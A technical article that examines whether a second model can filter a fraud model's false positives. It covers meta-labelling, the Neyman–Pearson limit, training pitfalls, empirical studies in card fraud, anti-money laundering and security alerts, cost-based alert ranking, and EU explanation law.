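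Milliman's second model follows a single classifier and covers only its alerts, unlike stacking, which combines several models and covers every case. The first model's predicted class is useless as an input to the second because it is "positive" for every alert. The first model's score can still be useful unless it is the same for every alert, as in the insurance example.

The method most similar to Milliman's recipe comes from finance. In *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, López de Prado (2017) recommends "meta-labelling", which uses one model to predict whether a price will rise or fall and another to predict whether to act on that forecast. The first model should have high recall, even if that lowers its precision. The second learns from "meta-labels", which record whether each of the first model's bets made or lost money, and filters out the false positives. Its probability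 can also determine how much to bet, which has no exact counterpart in fraud alerts.

López de Prado says the aim is a higher F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the card payments example, the first model produces 136 true and 998 false positives and misses 34 frauds, which gives an F1 of 0.21. If a second model kept 90% of the true positives and 10% of the false ones, F1 would rise to 0.62. But the second model can only remove alerts, so it cannot raise recall. Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) found in *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* that a second model raised precision but lowered recall in stock market forecasts. Raising the first model's threshold usually has the same effect and needs no second model, so a fair test compares the two methods at the same recall.

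Hudson & Thames' *Meta Labeling (A Toy Example)* illustrates the method with handwritten digits. A logistic regression picks out 3s from a set of 3s and 5s, with its threshold set low so that it misses few 3s. The second model receives the image's features and the first model's prediction, and an image counts as a 3 only if both models' outputs are positive. Hudson & Thames report an improvement over the first model at its low threshold, which doesn't show whether a higher threshold or a better single model would have worked as well.

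Computer security has a similar practice called alert filtering. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) distinguishes it from tuning the detector, because a filter works on existing alerts without changing the detector. The filter should suppress at least a set share of all alerts but as few real attacks as possible. By these measures, the second model in the insurance example suppresses 40% of all alerts and 6% of the alerts that are real frauds. *APHRODITE* (2006) describes an earlier system by Pietraszek that learns from labelled alerts to classify new ones as true or false positives.

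### Why two models can't beat the best single one

The first model flags a claim if its score $s_1(x)$ reaches a threshold $t_1$, and the second keeps the alert if its score $s_2(x)$ reaches $t_2$. If both use the same features $x$, the two models together are just another rule for flagging claims based on $x$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933, limits how good any such rule can be.

Let $f_1(x)$ be the share of frauds that have features $x$, and $f_0(x)$ the share of legitimate claims that have them. According to the lemma, no rule with the same false positive rate has a higher recall than the rule that flags claims where $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ exceeds a cut-off $k$. This ratio ranks claims in the same order as the true probability of fraud $Q$, because by Bayes' theorem

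$$\frac{Q(x)}{1-Q(x)}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $r$ is the share of frauds among all claims.

The proof is short. Let $a^*(x)$ be 1 if the lemma's rule flags $x$ and 0 if it does not, and define $a(x)$ in the same way for any other rule. For every $x$,

$$\bigl(a^*(x)-a(x)\bigr)\bigl(f_1(x)-k f_0(x)\bigr)\ge 0,$$

because $a^*$ is 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. Adding this up over all $x$ gives

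$$\text{recall}^*-\text{recall}\ \ge\ k\,(\text{FPR}^*-\text{FPR}),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate claims that a rule flags. If the two rules have the same false positive rate, the right side is zero, so the other rule's recall can't be higher.

In the insurance example, the insurer could get the second model's gain by improving the first model. It could add a term for a high billing rate at a specialist clinic, so that the model scores the two groups at 0.10 and 0.97. With the threshold still at 0.5, the same 60 claims would become alerts. An improved first model might also find more of the roughly 277 frauds among the 4,900 claims below the threshold, which the second model never receives.

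Traders have made a less formal version of this argument. In the forum post *why meta labeling is not a silver bullet*, Baldisserri argues that there is no reason a second model should find more information in the same data than the first did. If it did, adding more models would keep improving the results forever.

The first part of the argument assumes that the first model has already used all the information in its features, but the MCGrad results at Meta suggest that many models haven't. The second part shows only that the gains must eventually run out, as they do with MCGrad's repeated corrections. Baldisserri also ran a small trading experiment in which the second model lowered average risk-adjusted returns, but a test of one simple strategy can't settle whether a second model helps in general.

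Calculations that treat the two models as independent can make the same limit hard to see. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes language models that look for security flaws, with a second judge that checks the first one's positives. If the two models' errors are independent given the true answer, their true positive rates multiply, and so do their false positive rates. In the card example, the first model flags 80% of frauds and 1% of legitimate payments. A second model that passes 90% of frauds and 10% of legitimate payments would lower these rates to 72% and 0.1%. That leaves 122 true and 100 false positives, a precision of 55%.

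Two models with the same features and similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model repeats the first one's error on half of the false positives and passes 10% of the other half, it passes 549 false positives instead of 100, and precision is only 18%. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, for example by using another kind of evidence. An insurer can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the second model's rates on the first model's alerts, because those rates include any shared mistakes.

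### When a second model still helps

The Neyman–Pearson limit compares the pair with an ideal model, but the insurer's actual first model may be worse than that. A second model can help when the first misses an interaction between features, as in the specialist-clinic example. Logistic regression is more likely to miss one than gradient-boosted trees, which can learn interactions themselves. The insurer may also be unable to retrain the first model because it comes from a supplier.

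The first model may not have learned from outcomes. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes scoring rules that investigators write by hand. One rule might give a score of 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. The investigators choose that score themselves, so a second model trained on how such alerts turned out has a lot of room to improve on it. López de Prado likewise recommends adding a second model to a simple one based on economic theory, and Baldisserri accepts that this can help.

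Another possibility is that the first model was trained for a different goal. A reply to Baldisserri describes two shares, one whose price rises by 5% and one whose price falls by 5%. Forecasts of +15% and −15% have the same squared error as forecasts of −5% and +5%, but only trading on the first pair makes money. A second model that predicts whether the direction is right can tell such forecasts apart. Baldisserri answers that training a single model for the real goal would be better, which is sound advice if the goal is easy to express as a training objective.

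New data can raise the limit on how well a second model ranks alerts. If $Z$ is information that the first model lacks, the best possible ranking is by $P(Y=1\mid X,Z)$ instead of $P(Y=1\mid X)$. Giving $Z$ to the first model would work at least as well in principle, but $Z$ may be too slow or too expensive to collect for every case. A card system has a few milliseconds to decide whether to block a payment. In the card example, a second model would check only 1,134 of 100,000 payments, so the bank could look up the merchant or the delivery address for each one.

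The finance literature treats new information as a separate source of gains. Hudson & Thames' *Meta-Labeling*, a collection of code and summaries for several papers, describes how Jacques Francois Joubert divides meta-labelling into three components and tests each in a controlled experiment. A later paper in the collection, by Thumm, Barucca and Joubert, calls two of these components "information advantage" and "modeling for false positives". An insurer that sees an improvement would want to know which one produced it, because better modelling of the same features could go into the first model instead.

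The second model can also learn from better labels. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, investigators phone cardholders about the payments they examine, so those labels are recent and usually reliable. Most other payments are labelled genuine only because nobody disputes them within a set time, such as a month. The paper trains one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combines their predictions. Both classifiers score every payment, so the method differs from Milliman's, but it also benefits from checked outcomes.

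### Train on alerts that are new to the first model

Step 2 of Milliman's recipe has a serious flaw. It takes the alerts from the first model's training data, where a flexible model makes fewer mistakes than it does on new cases. If no fraudulent claim has the same features as a legitimate one, a decision tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds only one kind of claim gets every training claim right. The second model then has no false positives to learn from, although the tree will produce plenty on new claims.

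Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose 95% of the alerts in the training data are true positives, but only 62% of new alerts are. The second model would learn that alerts are nearly always right. If it also receives the first model's score, it would learn to rely too much on high scores, because in the training data they partly reflect memorised answers. A model with only three weights, like the one in the insurance example, can memorise very little, so the flaw would hardly matter.

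The remedy is to use held-out predictions, meaning predictions for cases that the first model did not train on. Ting and Witten describe the usual procedure, which an insurer could follow with five parts:

1. Divide the past claims into five parts.
2. Train the first model on four parts and score the fifth. Repeat this until every part has scores from a model that did not train on it.
3. Apply the threshold to these scores and train the second model on the resulting alerts.
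4. Train the final first model on all the claims.

The final version of the first model will differ slightly from the five temporary ones, and so will its alerts. Prodromidis and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate validation set, which leaves less data for training the first model. Either way, to test the two models together, the insurer needs further claims that were not used to train either model.

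Splitting the data into random parts can still leak information between them. When investigators find a fraud, they typically check all recent payments on the same card, so one fraud can produce several similar labelled cases. If the model is trained on some of these and tested on others, it can learn to identify the card instead of the signs of fraud. All payments from one card should therefore go into the same part. López de Prado describes a related problem with prices, where the outcomes of neighbouring cases depend on overlapping periods. He proposes removing training cases that overlap with the test cases, together with a short stretch of cases that follow the test period.

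*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) uses held-out images to train a second neural network that predicts whether a first one will classify an image correctly. This avoids Milliman's flaw, but the reported results can't all be right. On one dataset, the first network is correct for 64.1% of all images. If the second network selects 80% of the images, at most 80.1% of those can be correct (64.1 / 80), even if they include every image the first network classified correctly. Yet the reported figure for combining the second network with the first one's confidence is 81.1%. The reported results for the second network alone almost exactly match the maximum for nearly every percentage of images selected. The small gains over ranking by the first network's confidence are therefore not reliable evidence.

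### Too few outcomes, and the wrong ones

The second model in the insurance example is trained only on alerts, which excludes 98% of the claims. This focuses it on the cases that matter to investigators, but also makes chance patterns more likely to mislead it. Suppose the insurer has 20 closed alerts, of which 12 were frauds and 8 were not. A feature unrelated to fraud that marks 4 of the 20 has a 1.4% chance of marking only false positives. With 50 such features, there is a 52% chance that at least one marks only false positives. A second model could easily learn to use that feature as a reliable sign of a false positive.

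The 40 alerts from specialist clinics are stronger evidence. Four of them were frauds, which gives a 95% confidence interval for their precision of about 3% to 24%, far below the average of 62%. The insurer can be fairly sure that these alerts are fraudulent less often than average, but not that their true precision is 10%.

Many alerts also have no recorded outcome, because investigators can check only a few a day. According to *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, this introduces selection bias into the labels. If investigators choose alerts using only features that the second model also sees, the examined cases still give the right probability for each combination of features, although some combinations may have no examples. If they also use other information, the recorded probabilities can be wrong. Suppose investigators follow up tip-offs and examine only 8 of the 40 specialist-clinic alerts,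 including all 4 frauds. The recorded precision is then 50%, while the true precision is 10%.

Treating unexamined alerts as legitimate creates the opposite error. *APHRODITE* describes an intrusion detection system that counts an alert as a false positive if it receives no feedback on it within a set period. Suppose the insurer does this, and investigators examine only half of the 60 alerts from other clinics. They find 29 frauds, so the recorded precision is 29 / 60, or 48%, although the true figure is 97%. A second model trained on these labels would partly predict which alerts investigators examine rather than which are fraudulent.

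The second model can make this problem worse. Once it sets aside all alerts from specialist clinics, nobody examines them, and the insurer stops learning how they turn out. If fraudsters then move to specialist clinics, the records will contain no sign of it. To detect such a shift, the insurer would have to keep examining some of the alerts the second model rejects.

Such changes over time are known as drift. Customers and fraudsters change their behaviour, which can make any fraud model out of date. The first model also changes when the insurer retrains it, and *Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes systems that retrain their models every day. The retrained model may flag claims unlike any that the second model was trained on. If the second model uses the first one's score as an input, a score of 0.8 may also no longer mean what it did. The insurer should therefore retest the second model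 whenever it updates the first.

### The second model's explanations have the same blind spot

SHAP explains the second model's prediction, which can also be wrong. Zitouni and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that with SHAP on this model, "it becomes clear which one is a false positive". All 40 alerts from specialist clinics get the same explanation, in which clinic type lowers the probability of fraud from 62% to 10%, though 36 are legitimate claims and 4 are frauds. Among the other 60 alerts, the 2 legitimate claims look exactly like the 58 frauds.

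The second model's probability helps the investigator most. If that probability is correct for every combination of features, the earlier proof also applies to the second model, and its SHAP values add no information about whether the alert is true beyond the probability itself. They can still show the investigator what to check. For example, if clinic type is the reason for the 10%, the investigator could look up whether the provider really is a specialist clinic, since a fraudulent provider might have registered as one to make its high bills look normal.

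## Have second models separated true from false positives in practice?

Zitouni and colleagues write in the Milliman note that a second model with SHAP can substantially reduce the time investigators spend on legitimate claims. The note gives no figures, such as how many false positives the second model removed or how many frauds it removed with them. It cites Zitouni's KU Leuven master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Practice*, for the full research. The evidence therefore has to come from other studies, but few of them follow this method exactly. In many, the second model also had information that the first one lacked, and that information may be the real source of the gain.

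### One model or two, on nine datasets

The closest test is *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations* (Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind the clustering study described earlier. It compared a single classifier with two-step systems on nine datasets. Seven are public: the Adult, Heloc and European card data, a bank's marketing campaigns, loans from the Lending Club platform, and two sets of simulated payments. The other two, with 29,200 transaction records and 389,451 financial requests, come from a bank that kept their content confidential.

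The two-step systems work like this:

1. Train a gradient boosting model on the original features and use it to flag cases.
2. Calculate the SHAP values of each case under this model.
3. Train a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, on the original features, and another on the SHAP features.
4. Pass the flagged cases to one of the two networks, and keep an alert only if the network's score is also above a threshold.

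The main measure is the F1 score of the whole system, so a second model gains by removing false positives and loses by removing true ones. These are the scores, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | One model | Second model on original features | Second model on SHAP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 71.40 | 69.11 | 72.62 |
| Bank marketing | 60.04 | 59.79 | 61.89 |
| European card data | 99.19 | 95.25 | 99.91 |
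| Heloc | 72.56 | 72.59 | 72.47 |
| Lending Club | 52.93 | 52.57 | 53.03 |
| Simulated payments (PaySim) | 98.97 | 99.06 | 99.31 |
| Simulated payments (ULB) | 52.44 | 52.47 | 52.60 |
| Private dataset 1 | 87.65 | 83.48 | 87.63 |
| Private dataset 2 | 90.38 | 78.82 | 91.61 |

The SHAP version had the best F1 on seven of the nine datasets, but its lead over the single model was small. The median gain was 0.34 points and the largest was 1.85. Some of the gain may be noise. For the ULB data, the paper reports two F1 scores for the same single model, 52.44 in one table and 51.95 in another. On five of the nine datasets, the single model and the SHAP version differ by less than this 0.49-point discrepancy.

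Arslan and colleagues used a Friedman/Nemenyi test, which ranks the systems on each dataset and compares their average ranks. For F1, the average rank is 1.33 for the SHAP version, 2.11 for the single model and 2.56 for the version on original features. With three systems and nine datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 0.97 to be significant at their chosen 10% level. The SHAP version was therefore significantly better than the version on original features, but not significantly better than the single model. Nine datasets are too few to detect a small advantage over the single model, so one may still exist.

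The near-perfect scores on the European card data and PaySim are a poor guide to performance on a real queue. In the 2026 card study described earlier, the best model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.766 on the same card data, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 99. The researchers who reported the near-perfect scores may have balanced the classes before testing. If they did not, their first model made so few mistakes that the second had almost nothing to remove. They do not report how many false positives the second model removed on any dataset, or how many true positives it lost.

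### Why the original features did badly

In the table, a second model that uses the original features, as Milliman's recipe does, did worse than no second model on six of the nine datasets. On the second private dataset, it lowered F1 by more than 11 points. Much of the damage probably comes from the choice of a neural network, so this is weaker evidence against the recipe than it looks.

The second model's lowest threshold was 0.1, so one option was to keep the first model's best threshold and remove only the alerts that the second model scored below 0.1. The best F1 on the second private dataset was 78.82, so this option can't have done better. An F1 that low is possible only if the second model scored at least a fifth of the true positives below 0.1. A network that does this is a poor model of that dataset, wherever it is used in the system.

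Neural networks often learn badly from features on very different scales, such as age and income, and the paper does not mention rescaling them. SHAP values are all on the same scale as the first model's score. That score can also be calculated from them, whereas the network with original features did not have it. A fairer test of the recipe, which Arslan and colleagues do not report, would give a second gradient boosting model the original features and the first model's score.

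It is also unclear whether the paper's second models learned from alerts alone, as Milliman recommends. The description of the training suggests that the networks learned from all cases, but the paper later suggests that having few flagged cases to train on may have limited the second model's performance.

Another result supports the first reading. Arslan and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the second model rechecks the cases that the first did not flag. The SHAP version's best F1 was 72.62 in both arrangements on Adult, and 91.61 and 91.62 on the second private dataset. This agreement is surprising, because removing false positives and recovering missed cases are different tasks. It would make sense if the best thresholds sent nearly every case to the second model, which would then make almost all the decisions. The small gain would then come from a slightly better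 classifier for all cases, and would be little evidence about sorting alerts.

The choice of thresholds also favoured the two-step systems. The single model had nine thresholds, 0.1 to 0.9, while each two-step system had 81 pairs. The published figures are the best results, with no mention of separate data for choosing the thresholds. Suppose all settings were equally good and their measured F1 varied by chance, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 81 would look 1.2 points too good, and the best of nine 0.7 points. Real settings share most of their errors, so the bias is probably smaller than this half-point difference. The bias isn't enough to make a bad second model look good, since the version on original features had the same 81 pairs, but it could account for part of a median gain of 0.34.

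Arslan and colleagues reasoned that if SHAP values help people check alerts, they may also help algorithms. In their experiments, Weerts and colleagues did not find that SHAP values helped people. The method could still work, because an algorithm can compare SHAP values with the outcomes of thousands of past alerts, which the participants could not do.

One earlier result favours SHAP features. According to Arslan and colleagues, Lin (2018), in *Application-grounded evaluation of predictive model explanation methods*, found that a false-positive filter using SHAP features worked better than a model using the original features. This was a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, and two of its advisers later wrote the alert study with Weerts. The summary by Arslan and colleagues contains no figures and does not show whether the SHAP values helped by themselves or only because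 they contain the score.

### A second opinion on price forecasts

In finance, Hudson & Thames used their *Research Update, March 2019* (2019) to recommend meta-labelling to every fund. They announced improved results on new data but gave no numbers. Isufaj and colleagues do give numbers, for a pair of models. The first, Chronos, forecasts whether the price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, will rise or fall. They trained the second on Chronos's forecasts to predict which are reliable.

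| Forecast | Models | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | First only | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| Rise | Both | 70% | 7% | 13% |
| Fall | First only | 32% | 46% | 38% |
| Fall | Both | 83% | 4% | 8% |

By these figures, the second model removed about 93% of the wrong forecasts and 87% of the right ones for rises, and 99% of the wrong ones and 91% of the right ones for falls. It had some ability to tell them apart, especially for falls, but F1, which meta-labelling is meant to raise, dropped sharply in both cases.

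Isufaj and colleagues accept the loss of recall because professional traders act only when a gain is very likely. A trader can wait for the next opportunity, but an insurer that dismissed nine in ten of the frauds it had flagged would lose most of the benefit of flagging them. The study also doesn't compare the second model with simply keeping the first model's most confident forecasts, so the higher precision doesn't show that a second model was necessary. The paper mentions no data for the second model beyond prices and the first model's forecasts.

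### Better features instead of a second model

A bank can also reduce false positives by giving a new first model more information. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, using 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's existing model used only details of the transaction, such as the amount and the merchant. The researchers added features from the card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where the customer had used it. They created these features automatically with Deep Feature Synthesis, an algorithm that combines simple operations such as counts and averages.

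They trained one random forest with the card's history and one without it, which helps separate the effect of the new features from that of the new model. The test data held 1.85 million transactions, including about 43,000 frauds. All the thresholds in this table let the models catch about 89% of the frauds:

| Model | False positives | Frauds missed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing model | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
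| Random forest, transaction only | 162,302 | 5,061 | €915,129 |
| Random forest, with card history | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| Transaction only, weighted by amount | 214,705 | 4,607 | €877,447 |
| With card history, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

Without any new data, the random forest produced 44% fewer false positives than BBVA's model. Adding the card's history removed 67% of the remaining false positives. The 44% may overstate the random forest's advantage, because it had trained on the same kind of sample as the test data, while BBVA had presumably built its model for all payments.

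The model with card history missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's, or 1% of all the frauds, but the cost of missed frauds rose from €125,000 to €639,000. This increase more than cancelled the savings from fewer false positives. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each score by the payment amount before applying the threshold. This version missed 12 fewer frauds than BBVA's model, produced 54% fewer false positives and cost €190,000 less. The number of lost true positives is therefore not enough to judge a model when some are worth far more than others.

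These savings may not carry over to the whole bank, because every card in the test had at least one fraud in the data. About 2.3% of the test transactions were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.01% of the full 900 million. Legitimate payments on all the other cards would add false positives that the test left out.

BBVA could have kept its old model and used the card's history in a second model that checked the alerts. That would probably have removed many false positives too, and the improvement would have seemed to come from adding a second model rather than from using the history. The history would not need to be recent. When the researchers updated the history features only every 35 days, the amount-weighted model kept its precision, though the savings fell to €123,000.

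### Money-laundering alerts

Banks usually look for money laundering with hand-written rules that follow regulators' requirements. As with hand-written fraud rules, a second model that learns from past outcomes has a lot of room to improve on them.

Researchers at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud detection software, tested a second model on a bank's real alerts. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) used about half a million flagged transfers between 400,000 accounts, covering roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. The researchers trained the second model on the oldest 60% of the data and tested it on the most recent 30%, so that it learned only from data older than the test data.

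The first version used about 100 features of each account's own history, such as the total it had sent in the past week. With the threshold set to remove 80% of the false positives, it kept close to 80% of the true ones. The researchers then built a graph, a network with accounts as points and transfers as links. From this they added the number of accounts each account dealt with and the same counts for its neighbours. This raised the share of true positives kept by 11.6 percentage points, to just over 90%.

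If 300 of 10,000 alerts are true, removing 80% of the 9,700 false positives would leave 1,940. The version without the graph would also remove about 60 true positives, while the version with the graph would remove fewer than 30. Precision would rise from 3% to about 12%, so about seven in eight of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Adding the graph data halved the number of true positives lost. The cause of the rest of the improvement is less clear, because the first version both learned from outcomes and had account histories that the rules may not have used. Eddin and colleagues did not test a model that had only the rules' inputs.

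They also tried features that measure how easily a random path through the graph reaches an account already known to be suspicious. Together with the counts, these raised the gain to 15.5 points, but only if investigators' decisions were available immediately. With a realistic delay of a week, the path features gave no improvement over the counts alone. The labelling may also have helped these features, because the researchers marked both accounts in a suspicious transfer as suspicious, so every suspicious account had a link to another one.

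Other results from banks are smaller or less complete. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of the suspicious cases. Missing the other 20% is a serious drawback, even though the model halved the work. *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) mentions an evaluation in which machine learning with graph features reduced false positives by 20% to 30%, but does not give the number of true positives lost. Banks rarely share such data, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes how this confidentiality limits comparisons between methods and has led researchers to create synthetic alerts instead.

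### Security alerts

Companies that monitor computer networks have published results on a similar problem with much larger queues. *That Escalated Quickly* (Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that removed 54% of false positives while keeping 95.1% of the alerts that needed action. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that examines how a suspicious program started, including the command that launched it. On tens of millions of alerts, it improved the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold. If that means the ratio of true to false positives, the same improvement would raise precision in the card payments example from 12% to 45%. The gain came from context that the original detection rules had not used well, so it supports using better information at least as much as it supports adding a second model.

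The security company Sophos let a second model close alerts on its live queue. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes six months in which the system processed about 3.1 million alerts. It closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them, and wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved an investigation. In an earlier set of 1.2 million alerts, analysts had investigated 13%. If the share was the same on the live queue, the system removed about 70% of the false positives and roughly 5,700 true positives.

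Most of those losses did little harm, because one attack often sets off several alerts. In all but two of the cases Turcotte and colleagues know of, the system passed on another alert from the same attack. They traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

The company can estimate its losses because it sends analysts a sample of the alerts the system would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category. It also keeps automatically closed alerts out of the training data. This avoids the blind spot of an insurer that stops examining alerts from specialist clinics.

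Most of the system's inputs are new data. They record how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, for the same client and across all clients. They also record how analysts treated other alerts about the same user or machine. To see what the model adds, Turcotte and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that scores each alert by how often analysts had found alerts of its category to be malicious. On a public set of 2.7 million alerts from simulated attacks, both methods removed about 95% of the alerts. The rule removed 12.4% of the malicious alerts, and the model removed 9.0%. The rule therefore gave most of the benefit on these data using only past decisions, although the model's advantage may be larger on Sophos's more varied alerts.

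An insurer could easily copy this by recording what share of each provider's earlier alerts turned out to be fraud. Models trained on individual claims often lack this record, which could be added to either the first model or the second. The record would also carry over investigators' mistakes. Turcotte and colleagues count an alert as a true positive if an analyst chose to investigate it, so an attack that analysts consistently overlook would not be counted in the 1.36%, and the system would be trained to miss it too.

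## How should investigators decide which alerts to examine first?

Even with a second model, a team may receive more alerts than it can examine. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the hours worked by teams fighting financial crime. If a team has time for only $k$ alerts, the precision of the $k$ it picks matters more than the precision of the whole queue. The money at stake in each alert and the harm an investigation can do to an innocent person also matter.

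### Probability, money and harm

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is a true positive. Let $L$ be the loss that an investigation would prevent if it is, $H$ the harm it would do if it is not, and $c$ the cost of the investigators' time. If investigations always reach the right answer, the expected value of examining the alert is

$$V=pL-(1-p)H-c.$$

When all investigations take equally long, the team does best by examining the $k$ alerts with the highest $V$, skipping any whose $V$ is negative. Swapping in an alert with a higher $V$ would improve any other selection. If $L$, $H$ and $c$ are the same for every alert, ranking by $V$ is the same as ranking by probability, which also gives the highest expected precision.

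The two rankings differ when the amounts differ. Suppose an insurer has these five alerts, and investigating a legitimate claim does €2,000 of harm through delays and lost customers. The table leaves out the cost of the investigators' time:

| Alert | Probability of fraud | Amount | Expected loss | Expected loss minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | €1,000 | €900 | €700 |
| B | 80% | €2,000 | €1,600 | €1,200 |
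| C | 62% | €5,000 | €3,100 | €2,340 |
| D | 30% | €20,000 | €6,000 | €4,600 |
| E | 12% | €15,000 | €1,800 | €40 |

If a team with time for two alerts ranked them by probability, it would pick A and B and could expect to find 1.7 frauds (85% precision) and save €2,500. If it ranked them by expected loss, it would pick D and C and could expect to find only 0.92 frauds (46% precision) but save €9,100. BBVA's estimated costs fell for the same reason when Wedge and colleagues multiplied each score by the payment amount.

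Counting the harm keeps D and C at the top but moves E from third place to last. If an investigation costs more than €40, examining E loses money even when the team has time to spare. Investigations can also differ in length. If D takes ten hours and C takes two, D is worth €460 an hour and C is worth €1,170, so a team short of time should start with C.

$H$ is partly a value judgment. An insurer can estimate how many customers it loses, but a welfare office has to decide how much weight to give a week's delay for someone with no savings.

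### Picking the alerts with the most convincing explanations

An investigator who sees a SHAP chart for every alert might start with the charts that look most like fraud. In the earlier home-visit example, all the alerts had the same score, but 22 of the 50 from new providers were frauds, compared with 40 of the 50 from home visits. High bills probably look more suspicious from a new provider than from a home visit, so a team might examine the 50 new-provider alerts first. It would find 22 frauds, compared with an average of 31 if it picked 50 alerts at random.

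Ranking alerts by their explanations can also find fewer frauds than ranking them by a good score. Suppose 50 alerts each have a 90% chance of being fraud, another 50 each have a 30% chance, and the team can examine 50. It would find 45 frauds on average if it examined the highest-scoring alerts. If it chose the alerts with the most appealing explanations, and that appeal was unrelated to fraud, it would find 30 on average. Its records would then cover mostly alerts with appealing explanations, so it would be unlikely to discover that the others were fraudulent just as often.

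Some systems now use a language model to write the explanation. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits in which a language model turns SHAP values into plain-language reasons for fraud officers. The system uses a language model instead of fixed templates so that the wording adapts to the type of fraud. The text is easier to read than a chart, but it uses the same SHAP values, and a language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a false positive.

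The system also calculates how far the fraud probability falls when it removes one of the client's counterparties from the transaction network. *ChequeMark* calls the result a causal explanation. Removing the counterparty does cause the probability to change, but that doesn't show the counterparty took part in fraud.

### What an explanation is good for

An explanation can tell an investigator where to start. For each feature that raised the score, the investigator can ask what would confirm the suspicion and what would clear it up:

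| Reason for the flag | Evidence for fraud | Evidence against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| New provider | Nobody practises at the registered address | An old clinic has changed its name |
| High billing rate | Patients deny having had the treatments | Medical records show unusually complex cases |

The left column comes from the model and would be the same whether the alert was a true or a false positive. The other two columns require information that the model did not have, from a register, a phone call or a file.

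Evidence of this kind changes the probability of fraud. Suppose patients deny having had the treatment in 80% of fraudulent claims and, because they forget or are confused, in 5% of legitimate ones. For an alert with a 62% chance of fraud, a denial raises the chance to 96%, and a confirmation lowers it to 26%. If the score is right for that combination of features, reading the SHAP chart leaves the chance at 62%.

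An explanation also belongs in the case record. Sharma defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. An insurer would need to store the score, the model version, the attributions and the background data used to compute them. It should record the investigator's findings separately, because a later reader could otherwise mistake a large attribution for something the investigator found.

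### What EU law requires

People affected by a decision may also have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives them this right if the decision was based on a high-risk AI system and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. SHAP can help explain the system's role, but the organisation also has to say what it found and why that justified the decision.

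The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A welfare model is therefore likely to fall under the high-risk rules, while a bank's card fraud model usually will not.

Under Articles 14 and 26, the people overseeing a high-risk system must also have the training and authority to do so. They must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

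The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers banks and insurers as well. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A decision therefore probably still counts as fully automated if an employee approves every flag without looking into it.

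Where Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the original insurance model, for instance, the claim in the worked example would have scored 18% instead of 62% with an ordinary billing rate, and would not have become an alert. SHAP values show this directly only for additive models, as the earlier heart disease example showed.

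None of these rules makes an explanation of the score proof that the flag is right, because an organisation can explain a false positive accurately and in full.

### Starting with the score

A calibrated score is the simplest sign of which alerts are doubtful, and any other method should have to outperform it. Calibration matters more when the team ranks alerts by expected loss than when it ranks them by probability. Suppose the other scores in the table are right, but only 14% of past alerts with alert D's score of 0.30 were fraud. Correcting D's score leaves the order by probability unchanged, but it lowers D's expected loss from €6,000 to €2,800, which puts D behind C.

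In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline method for detecting misclassified cases. It treats a low probability for the classifier's chosen class as a sign of error. In tests on images, text and speech, wrong classifications tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones, even where the probabilities were too high.

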